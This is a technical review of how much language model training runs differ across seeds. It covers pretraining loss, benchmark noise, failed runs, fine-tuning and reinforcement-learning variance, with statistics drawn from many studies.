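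Language models trained twice with the same seed can still end with different losses. Li, Fan and Li (2026), in *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, tested two new optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. They repeated eight of the runs with the same recipe and nominally the same seed. The final losses differed by 0.0001 to 0.0029, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0009. They didn't trace the cause, but a likely one is the order of arithmetic on their eight GPUs.

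Those differences are small, but so are the improvements that optimizer researchers look for. On a model with 720 million weights, one of the new optimizers, Muon-NSR, first reached a loss of 2.7916, lower than the 2.7929 of the other, Muon-VS. In the repeats, the order reversed, with Muon-NSR at 2.7945 and Muon-VS at 2.7927. Muon-NSR's lead over the best optimizer from earlier work shrank from 0.0041 to 0.0012.

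### Computers are deterministic, so is anything irreducible?

Thomas ran the same code with the same seed on two rented machines more than a month apart, and all the weights in the finished models were identical bit for bit. This supports the claim that the outcome of a run is fixed in advance, because a computer does exactly what its program specifies. Someone could conclude from this that no part of the error is truly irreducible.

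A forecaster who knows the seeds as well as the recipe faces only the part of the variance σ² that the hardware causes. For the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, knowing every seed would lower the standard deviation only from 0.26 to 0.22 points, removing about 28 percent of the variance, because differences in arithmetic alone produced a standard deviation of 0.22. On hardware that always adds in the same order, as in Thomas's runs, the seeds and the code together determine the result, so the formal noise floor is zero.

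A floor of zero on forecast error means that a perfect forecast exists, but finding it requires working out what billions of weights will do over many thousands of steps. The forecaster could carry out every operation in the right order, but that would mean doing the training run itself, which takes the same compute and time.

Approximate calculations take less compute, but they lose most of the benefit of knowing the seed. A forecaster might simulate the run with fewer digits or a smaller model, but the errors would be far larger than a one-bit change to the starting point, which was enough to bring back a standard deviation of 0.21 points. By the same numbers, any rule that gives the same forecast for starting points one bit apart can remove at most about a third of the variance.

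A forecaster needs only the final score, which some formula might still, in principle, predict without tracking every weight. But to remove the rest of the variance, the formula would have to correctly predict different scores for starting points that differ only in the tenth decimal place. To a forecaster without such a formula, the variation between seeds is effectively random, even on a fully deterministic machine.

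### Can anyone recognize a lucky seed?

A more modest goal is to learn which starting weights tend to do well. This could help only to the extent that good weights stay good when everything else varies. When Summers and Dinneen fixed the initial weights and varied the rest, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.22 points. A forecaster who understood the initial weights perfectly could therefore remove about a quarter of the variance in accuracy. Fixing the weights didn't reduce the spread in test loss at all.

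Thomas's results are more encouraging. Fixing the initial weights reduced the spread by two thirds, and Thomas concluded that those weights mattered more than the randomness during training. If larger experiments confirmed this, researchers could try several sets of initial weights and keep the best one for later runs of the same network. They would still have to train each candidate at least once, unless they could tell from the weights alone which would do well.

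Carrying a lucky seed over to a larger model is harder, because the seed only determines a sequence of numbers, which the program uses to fill the weight matrices one after another. In a larger model, the same numbers end up in different places. Even a small change to the network can have this effect. When Thomas added bias weights to the attention layers, the program drew more numbers, so the other weights also changed under the same seed. Gensyn's generator computes each number directly from the seed and a position, which makes the draws identical on every type of chip, but a larger matrix still has positions that the smaller one lacked.

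Researchers can carry over a data order more easily, since a larger model can be trained on the same documents in the same sequence. But an order that gave good results in a smaller model may not do so in a larger one. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, data order on its own accounted for roughly 14 percent of the variance, and five runs per condition are too few to distinguish that from zero. The estimate also covers only one model size, and a larger model would have new initial weights, which could change the effect of the order.

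### What exactly repeatable training costs

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Determinism adds much less overhead. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown from deterministic cuDNN operations at about 15 percent. Qiang and colleagues report that most operations in current language models slow down little when made deterministic, but the gradient of attention can lose up to 37.9 percent of its speed. They rearranged the work so that processors spent less time waiting for their turn to add, which made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. For a whole layer of a model, the gain averaged about 5 percent. They also describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

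Reproducing a reinforcement-learning run also requires deterministic sampling, because the model's own answers become its training data. During sampling, the order of arithmetic can depend on how many answers the software generates at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for removing this dependence cut generation speed by about 61.5 percent. A later version reduced the speed by about 34 percent, and its developers extended the method to whole reinforcement-learning runs.

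Making training reproducible across different hardware slows it far more. Gensyn's software trained OPEN-1B 6.8 times more slowly than standard software on one machine with eight H100 chips, and 5.2 times more slowly on six machines. The actual run, which also computed a digital fingerprint of the model at every step, took almost 28 days to process 400 billion tokens on six machines. It would have taken about four days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for the standard software. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues used a less precise number format, and the final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than in a standard run of the same recipe. That gap is more than twenty times the standard deviation across seeds that Kim and colleagues measured, though they measured it for a different model.

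In return, anyone can check the training. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and an auditor with one ordinary computer can repeat a single step and compare the result bit for bit. This can expose undisclosed training data or a hidden backdoor. Engineers can also repeat a run exactly to reproduce a failure and look for its cause.

None of this narrows the spread over seeds. Kim and colleagues ran most of their experiments on deterministic hardware, and their losses still varied by 0.0082 when they changed the seeds. Keeping the same seed doesn't make a comparison between two recipes fair either, because changing the recipe also disturbs training and can change the run's trajectory.

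Thomas had fixed the seed at 42 to compare several changes to a recipe, including gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients. Clipping lowered the loss by 0.014 from the baseline of 3.692. But without clipping, changing the seed to 22 lowered the loss by 0.018, and changing it to 67 lowered the loss by 0.038. The original baseline had the highest loss of the seven seed combinations Thomas tried with the unchanged recipe, so every change had an advantage in the comparison. An exact rerun had reproduced the baseline loss of 3.691526 to the last digit, which gave no sign that the result was unlucky.

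## How much repeated pretraining runs differ

Most published repeats of pretraining differ much less in loss than Thomas's runs did. Benchmark scores vary more than loss does, relative to the improvements researchers hope to find.

### Loss

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested 16 combinations of five published improvements in a language model that uses about 51.5 million weights for each token. Each combination was trained on 300 million tokens with at least two seeds, which set the initial weights and the part of the data that the run read. Half the squared difference between two runs of the same combination gives only a rough estimate of σ². Sengupta pooled these estimates for 15 combinations with the variance of five runs of the sixteenth and got a σ of 0.0036 nats per token.

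Four of the five improvements were far larger than that. A mixture of experts, which gives the model many small specialist networks and uses only a few for each token, lowered the loss by 0.098 nats on average. The optimizer Muon lowered it by 0.051, a different memory mechanism in six of the eight attention layers by 0.037, and extra rescaling of the values inside the network by 0.019. The smallest of these gains is more than five times σ, so comparing one run with the change to one without it would almost always show the improvement. The fifth change, a gate on the output of attention, made an average difference of only 0.002 nats. If that is its true effect, the same comparison would show the correct direction about 64 percent of the time.

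Sengupta had first estimated the noise without repeats, using a standard shortcut that assumes most of the tested changes do nothing, so the spread of the measured effects mainly reflects chance. The resulting σ of about 0.020 was nearly six times too high because many of the changes did have an effect. By that estimate, the gain from the extra rescaling could have been due to chance.

Other small models show similar spreads. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a σ of 0.0027 over five seeds for a model with 50 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens. Almost none of that spread came from the limited size of the validation set. Kim and colleagues found a σ of 0.0082 for a larger model trained on much less text. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) compared ways of lowering the learning rate in models with 111 million to 1.7 billion weights.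 They used the same seed for their runs but noted that results at the scale of their main tests were very consistent across seeds.

The spread can also depend heavily on the training settings. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens each, for 12 to 20 passes per sample. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0002 with a batch size of 32, and about fifteen times as large, 0.0032, with a batch size of 256 and a higher learning rate. Three runs per setting give only rough figures, but the spread rose with each increase across the four batch sizes. A batch size of 64 was best in all three samples, with a loss about 0.024 below that of the next smaller size, so noise didn't affect which size was best.

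Differences during training can be larger than differences at the end. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the smoothed training losses of two runs of a model with 124 million weights differed by an average of roughly 0.011 to 0.016 nats over the whole run when either the initial weights or the data order changed. Three runs with the same seeds and matching effective learning rates differed by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats. Shared seeds can keep two training curves close if the recipes are similar enough, although Thomas's experiments show that they don't in every comparison.

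With a σ of 0.0036, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0051. A new architecture or optimizer can easily bring a larger improvement than that, but refinements to an already good recipe often can't. In the repeated runs by Li and colleagues, Muon-NSR kept a lead of 0.0012 over the best earlier optimizer, which would be well within the noise if σ is similar for their larger model.

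### Benchmark scores

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Academic comparisons of architectures commonly use this model size and token count. Accuracy on individual benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many of the gains that such comparisons report. Substantial variation remained when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. If the 2 to 4 points are the gaps between the best and worst of the eight runs, the standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.4 points, because eight draws from a normal distribution span 2.85 standard deviations on average.

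Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, were relatively stable. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same with larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The final HellaSwag scores had a σ of 0.12 points, compared with 0.87 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 1.75 on the programming problems of HumanEval and 2.04 on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

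Much of this difference probably comes from the number of questions. HellaSwag has 10,042, HumanEval 164 and COPA only 100. All ten models answered the same questions, but each one got some right that others got wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that answer question i correctly. If a run's luck on one question is unrelated to its luck on the others, then over N questions

σ² = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

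A hundred times as many questions would then make σ ten times smaller. But HellaSwag's σ is 17 times smaller than COPA's, so its individual answers must also vary less from run to run.

The question format also affects how much runs differ. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the 7-billion-weight models averaged 25.9 percent when they had to pick the letter of the right answer. That is about as good as guessing, and σ was 0.49 points. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the average rose to 37.5 percent and σ fell to 0.12 points.

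Measures based on a model's probabilities are often less noisy than counts of right answers. On ARC-Challenge, the average score was 46 times σ for right answers and 382 times σ for a probability measure. But this ratio doesn't show how well a measure separates good recipes from bad ones, since a score that barely changed between recipes could also have a high ratio. Heineman and colleagues used a more relevant ratio, the largest gap between models divided by the noise among late checkpoints. On benchmarks where Heineman's ratio was high, small models more accurately predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better model at a billion weights. The ratio accounted for 63 percent of the variation in this accuracy between benchmarks, while noise alone predicted it poorly.

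### Averages over many benchmarks

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) argued in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that benchmark noise should be low at nearly the same scale as Allen-Zhu's runs, although they trained each model only once because of the cost. Their method puts each document's web address in front of its text during the first 90 percent of training. For a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7.

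These conclusions are compatible, because Allen-Zhu looked at single benchmarks and Gao and colleagues looked mainly at an average. If ten benchmarks each have a σ of 1 point and their errors are independent, their average has a σ of 0.32 points. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, the changes in single benchmark scores ranged from −1.6 to +5.2 points, and trying to explain each one would be risky.

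Full repeats confirm that averages are steadier. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 400-million-weight model five times on each of two versions of a web dataset, one cleaned by its own tool and one by an earlier tool. The average score over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100, had a σ of 0.39 points for one version and 0.36 for the other. The means were 1.2 points apart, and the worst run on the new tool's version beat the best run on the earlier tool's version.

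However, the older tool in that test wasn't the strongest competitor. In single runs at the same size, the new dataset led the strongest competitor by 0.7 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so luck could explain much of that lead. Yu and colleagues also found an advantage in single runs of two larger models, so luck is less likely to explain the overall result. Gao and colleagues' gain similarly recurred at four model sizes and with three sources of text.

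Repeating both recipes shows more directly whether a gain holds up. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models with 3 billion weights, some of which were first trained on artificial sequences of brackets. Over three seeds, the models without bracket training averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Bracket training raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have suggested either that it helps with grammar or that it doesn't.

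Researchers can save money by repeating only the end of a run. In Gao and colleagues' method, for instance, the last tenth of training is a separate stage without web addresses, and researchers could repeat this stage several times from the same checkpoint. The resulting models would share the first nine tenths of their training, including the early phase when runs are most sensitive to small changes. A small spread among them would therefore be consistent with the larger differences among Allen-Zhu's full repeats.

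### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

The most systematic set of repeats covers small models. Pythia is a family of open language models for studying how training works, originally with one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), making 45 new runs and, with the originals, ten runs per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens and saved 154 checkpoints.

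The seed set both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training software shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences of equal length. Runs with different seeds therefore train on sequences that start and end at different points in the text and come in a different order.

Apart from two runs, models of the same size had similar accuracy throughout training and passed through the same phases of learning at about the same steps. Their answers to individual questions were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because the models began with the same wrong answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. Two runs can therefore have nearly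 equal scores while disagreeing on many questions, as expected if much of the noise is in individual answers and averages out across questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs, defined as those whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They used four benchmarks on which every size did better than guessing. They found two such runs, both of models with 410 million weights. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

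The weights of the two unusual runs showed signs of trouble long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted checkpoints into five states, using measures such as the average size and spread of the weights. The two runs entered one state too early and never reached the next in the normal way. But these signs weren't a useful early warning, because predicting the final score reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

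### Loss spikes and failed runs

A standard deviation poorly describes outcomes that are usually close together but occasionally far apart. If nine runs score 60 and a tenth scores 50, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, but any two runs differ by either 0 or 10 points. The bad run also raises the standard deviation that researchers use to judge it, so in a set of ten, no run can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however badly it fails.

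Some spikes pass quickly, but others turn into divergence, in which the loss stays high and the run is effectively lost. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied divergence in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* by inserting random tokens into clean training text. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, using 20 seeds for each setting. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. In one example with 1.3 billion weights and 15 percent random tokens, two of four seeds diverged, a third had spikes but recovered, and the fourth was stable.

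Divergence became more common with more random tokens and with larger models, especially deeper ones. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15 percent of runs when 5 percent of the tokens were random. On clean text, none of the 20 seeds diverged at any size. However, 20 runs in a row without divergence would still happen about 5 percent of the time if the true divergence rate were 14 percent.

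Even a small chance of failure can account for most of the run-to-run variance. Suppose a recipe normally has a σ of 0.004 nats, but 5 percent of its runs end 0.5 nats higher. The overall σ is then 0.11 nats, about 27 times as large. Three repeats would include no failure 86 percent of the time, and the experimenter would then conclude that σ is around 0.004. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 0.025 nats above the usual result, where almost no run ends, so it would be more informative to state the chance of failure separately.

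### Does the spread shrink with scale?

The table gives σ for the repeated runs, in nats per token for loss and in percentage points for benchmarks.

| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Runs | What varied | Measure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion | 5 | Initial weights and data order | Loss | 0.0027 |
| Sengupta | 51.5 million in use per token | 300 million | 35, over 16 recipes | Initial weights and part of the data used | Loss | 0.0036 |
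| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 200 million | 5 | Initial weights and data order | Loss | 0.0082 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 1 billion, repeated 12–20 times | 3 per batch size | Sample of text | Loss | 0.0002–0.0032 |
| Yu and colleagues | 400 million | 8.2 billion | 5 per dataset | Seed | Average of 22 tasks | 0.36–0.39 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 8 | Initial weights and data | Single benchmarks | About 0.7–1.4, estimated from the range |
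| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | – | 3 | Seed | Average of several tasks | 0.25 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 210 billion | 10 | Initial weights | Single benchmarks | 0.12–2.04 |

These figures don't show a clear trend with size. The smallest and largest values for loss differ by a factor of about 40, but batch size and learning rate together changed σ fifteenfold in a single model. The studies also differ in their data, training length and sources of randomness. Someone would have to repeat one recipe at several model sizes to isolate the effect of scale.

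The Pythia runs were similarly stable across sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, except that both failures happened at the largest size. If failures were equally likely at every size, both would occur at the largest size about 4 percent of the time. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that rare failures could become more common in larger models even if the ordinary spread between runs shrinks. But laboratories work to make their large runs stable, so one recipe's failure rate may not apply to another.

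The estimates of σ are very uncertain. If s is the standard deviation measured over n runs and the results are normally distributed, then (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Heineman and colleagues used this relation to decide how many checkpoints to compare. For three runs, the relation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for σ of about 0.5 to 6.3 times s. The interval is about 0.6 to 2.9 times s for five runs and 0.7 to 1.8 times s for ten.

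The σ of 0.25 points for the model with 3 billion weights comes from three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 1.6. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 0.010 nats for Thomas's σ of 0.019 nats. That is still well above Sengupta's estimate, which suggests that the large spread in Thomas's runs was not just a result of having only three.

Madaan and colleagues' ten models are among the largest that anyone has trained repeatedly from start to finish. The spread of the models' scores stayed fairly constant as the scores improved, which Madaan and colleagues took as a sign that the estimates might hold for longer training. Zhang and colleagues used more seeds, with models of up to 5.2 billion weights, but stopped each run after about 5 billion tokens.

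Researchers usually have only one run of a still larger model, so Heineman and colleagues, who studied models with up to 32 billion weights, used variation among late checkpoints as a substitute for variation between seeds. Researchers can't tell from it how often another seed would have caused a serious spike. The first training stage of the largest Olmo 3 model used about 120 times as much computation as one of Madaan and colleagues' runs, estimated by multiplying weights by tokens. Any σ for a run of that size is an extrapolation from much smaller runs.

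## How much repeated fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs differ

Fine-tuning a pretrained model costs much less than pretraining it, so researchers can repeat these later stages more often. The standard deviations they report across runs range from less than 0.1 to about 17 percentage points.

Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually more stable than training from scratch, where stability means that a small disturbance doesn't lead two networks to different solutions. Two similar networks can still get quite different scores, especially on a short test or when a small change in behavior affects many answers at once.

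### Why these stages can be noisy

Fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples and a few hundred steps, so the effects of data order have little time to average out. A short run may also end while the score is still rising quickly, so a model that learns slightly later scores much lower. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared several ways of rewarding a model in reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the models scored between 7.3 and 73.2 on HumanEval's programming problems, mostly because some had learned the answer format sooner. From the fifth pass on, most of their programming scores were similar. These runs differed in more than their seeds, but a seed can also affect how soon a model learns.

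Many recipes add new weights with random starting values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

adapted weights = W + B × A

B usually starts at zero and A at random values. The model therefore behaves at first exactly as it did before, but A's starting values affect the direction in which it starts to learn. The rank, the shared inner dimension of the two matrices, determines how many weights the method adds.

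*How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested several ranks on a model with 60 million weights that learned to turn questions into database queries. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 points when all the weights were trained, 1.3 points with rank 32 and 6.3 points with rank 2. The rank-2 models averaged only 31 percent correct, against 70 percent when all the weights were trained, so they may still have been improving quickly when training ended.

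Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward. The trainer then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem in that update.

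Runs on the same training questions can differ partly because chance affects which answers the model samples and training then reinforces, according to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and writes eight answers, there is a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) that all eight are wrong. With another seed, one answer may be right, and the update then makes similar answers more likely.

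This loop doesn't necessarily cause a large spread, because luck on single problems mostly cancels out if each update uses many of them. But sometimes very few problems contribute to an update. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used 16 problems per update, but for about 15 of every 16 problems, all the answers got the same reward and so contributed nothing. A typical update therefore depended on the answers to a single problem.

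### Fine-tuned classifiers and their individual answers

Around 2020, researchers mostly fine-tuned language models to sort texts into categories. They often used BERT, an early pretrained model, or its successor RoBERTa, and added a new output layer with random weights. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites three studies from 2020 as evidence that these models were highly sensitive to the seed. It also cites a 2022 review of 85 papers, which found that more than half used seeds in potentially risky ways and that 24 used a single fixed seed. These older measurements may not apply to current training, because models have become much larger, many now write their answers as text, and LoRA and reinforcement learning have become common.

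Bui and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa model with about 350 million weights and a Llama model with 3 billion, using ten seeds for each of twelve tasks. For RoBERTa, σ was 0.06 points on a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and 16.8 points on COPA, the test of cause and effect. For Llama, trained with LoRA, σ was 0.09 and 5.2 points on the same two tasks. RoBERTa's scores tended to vary less on tasks with more training examples, but the correlation was only −0.39.

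Failed runs may explain the largest spreads. Both benchmark collections that Bui and colleagues used include RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa averaged 85.0 (σ = 1.5) on one collection's version and 72.9 (σ = 16.7) on the other's. Six runs near 86 and four near 53, little better than guessing, would give almost the same average and spread as the second result.

Bui and colleagues also compared the models' individual answers across all 45 pairs of seeds. In one task, WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 68.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. On average, two RoBERTa models were both right on 58.8 percent of the questions and both wrong on 21.6 percent. Only one was right on the remaining fifth. These disagreements mostly cancel out in the total score, as they did for the Pythia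 models.

Llama's total scores varied less than RoBERTa's on most tasks, but its individual answers were not consistently more stable. The two models differed in both architecture and training method, so the experiment can't show which difference made the totals steadier.

### The Greek runs and their missing answer lines

Large modern models can also vary widely between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained LoRA adapters on roughly 60,000 Greek examples of step-by-step reasoning, for a model that has 36 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for each token.

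| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall score is the average of the scores in mathematics, common sense and logic. Logic alone accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the first two models. In each logic question, the model had to classify a statement as true, false or undecidable. In one comparison, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model classified correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model now called many of them undecidable. Its results on false and undecidable statements didn't change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's preferred answer rather than a loss of ability.

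The missing answer lines probably lowered the score too. The prompt included an instruction to end with a line giving the answer, but the second model left this line out 41 percent of the time. When the line was missing, the scoring program searched the rest of the text and could pick up the wrong option. In a related experiment, another fine-tuned model scored 74.6 on mathematics overall but 92.2 on the questions where it included the line. Missing lines can't explain every difference, though, since the first and third Greek models had nearly equal scores despite leaving the line out 10 and 3 percent of the time.

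In a related model, later reinforcement learning reduced the share of missing lines from 24 to 2.5 percent. Results might therefore vary less between seeds when training reliably teaches the answer format, though only repeated runs could confirm this.

Other behavior was much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos first compared datasets and training schedules using single runs. When they later varied the seed, accuracy ranged over 7.7 points. None of the differences they had found exceeded that range, and they withdrew five conclusions. The standard deviation over seeds was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Their largest difference, 6.3 points, was therefore about one standard deviation. The 95 percent confidence interval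 for the standard deviation over seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

One effect did persist across 15 separately trained models. The six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while the nine that then had a second phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. If the models were otherwise comparable, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the models were also trained on different versions of the data, and comparing only those trained on the same version gave much weaker evidence (p = 0.125).

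### Reinforcement learning for programming and search

Reinforcement learning can give much steadier scores than the Greek fine-tuning did. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems, running three seeds for each of three reward rules that differed in how demanding the program tests were. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the 7-billion-weight model and at most 0.5 points for the 32-billion-weight model.

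Zheng and colleagues consider this consistent with smaller models being more sensitive to chance. The two models also differed in family and earlier training, so size may not be the only cause. One run of the larger model took about 44 hours on 256 H100 chips, or more than 11,000 chip-hours, which helps explain why such repeats are rare.

The reasons programs failed varied more than the overall score. With the strictest reward, 49.0 percent of the larger model's programs for hard problems crashed or gave a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With the most lenient of the three rewards, 37.5 percent did, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The effect of the reward was still clear because it was much larger than the noise.

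For each model, the runs with different seeds all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the spread excludes variation from earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own results. Its three runs repeated only the last training stage and scored 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 on trivia questions, a σ of 1.0 point. Repeating every stage could give a larger spread.

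*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated three whole training recipes, two using reinforcement learning and one using supervised fine-tuning, with five seeds each. The models have 3 billion weights and answer questions by searching Wikipedia. σ was between 0.6 and 1.0 points on three tests with more than 3,000 questions each, and between 2.2 and 2.8 points on a test with only 125. For the average of seven tests, σ was 0.7 points for the supervised recipe and 0.8 for the other two, but five runs per recipe are too few to establish such a small difference.

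Short tests are noisier, but even a very long test doesn't remove all the variation between runs. The largest test that Ma and colleagues used has 14,267 questions. If chance affected each question independently, the standard deviation between runs on that test would be at most 0.42 points, but it was 0.7 to 0.9 points for the three recipes. Some of the variation must therefore have affected many questions together, as a change in answer format would.

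Averaging over the seven tests also reduced σ less than it would have if their errors were independent. The average had a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 points, while independent errors would have given about 0.4 to 0.5.

Some reinforcement learning varies more between runs. *What Broke & Why* reports a standard deviation of about 5 points for its own runs, which is larger than most published improvements.

### Effects that change sign

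Noise matters most when a method's true effect is small. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the training data included only those that agreed with its most common answer. Across three seeds, the model's score on 60 competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

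Evaluation noise explains very little of this disagreement. Xu and colleagues gave each model 128 attempts per problem, and the untrained model scored between 17.5 and 18.0 percent every time it was tested. When a stronger model wrote the solutions instead, the gains were 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points, so any one of those runs would have shown that the method worked.

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the most common answer. Three runs with different seeds all collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. Someone who stopped all three runs after one update would have seen only one collapse.

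The outcome can also depend on the seed when the training data contain errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a classification task in which 40 percent of the labels were wrong. The errors did no harm with one new seed, reduced performance by 11 percent with another, and made the model fail completely with a third.

Mendi and Bent found that a measure of behavior other than accuracy changed sign. Their model, which also has 8 billion weights, reads a group conversation, reasons in writing and decides whether to speak. They tested how much its decisions depended on the content of the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 percent of the original model's decisions, and replacing it with meaningless filler changed 40.3 percent. They took the difference, 12.6 points, as the effect of keeping the first half.

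They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct decisions. With three seeds, the same measure came out at +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each result was statistically significant by itself, but the significance tests accounted only for the choice of test conversations, not for variation between training runs.

A different reward, which also encouraged the model to depend on its reasoning, gave +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points. The averages for the two rewards differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.4. Comparing only one run of each could have shown anything from an 18-point benefit to a 5-point harm. Mendi and Bent therefore concluded that researchers should compare rewards over several training runs, no matter how many test questions they have.

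An apparent benefit from more training data can disappear when training is repeated with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a contest entry's error rate fell from 4.9 to 3.5 percent with one seed when the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Over three new seeds, the average error rate stayed between 4.0 and 4.1 percent at all four training-set sizes tested.

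### What would be a typical σ?

The table gives σ in percentage points. For recipes with only three published results per seed, the figures come from those results.

| Source | Training | Runs per recipe | Measure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion weights | 3 | Programming | 0.5 or less |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion weights | 3 | Programming | 0.7–1.0 |
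| Ma and colleagues | Supervised or reinforcement learning, 3 billion weights | 5 | More than 3,000 questions | 0.6–1.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | Same models | 5 | 125 questions | 2.2–2.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Training on its own solutions, 8 billion weights | 3 | 60 mathematics problems | 2.4 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | LoRA, 36 billion weights | 3 | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |
| Mendi and Bent | Reinforcement learning, 8 billion weights | 3 | Dependence on reasoning | 2.4–9.1 |
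| Bui and colleagues | All weights, 350 million | 10 | Twelve classification tasks | 0.06–16.8 |

If the recipe is stable and the model reliably follows the answer format, a reasonable first guess is that accuracy on a test with thousands of questions will differ by about 1 point between runs. Some recipes vary much less. In *AQLoRA* (2026), two LoRA methods for a 7-billion-weight model had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 points over three seeds. *StudentSim* (2026) reports 0.09 points for an average over 30 simulated chess players, after retraining the whole system three times.

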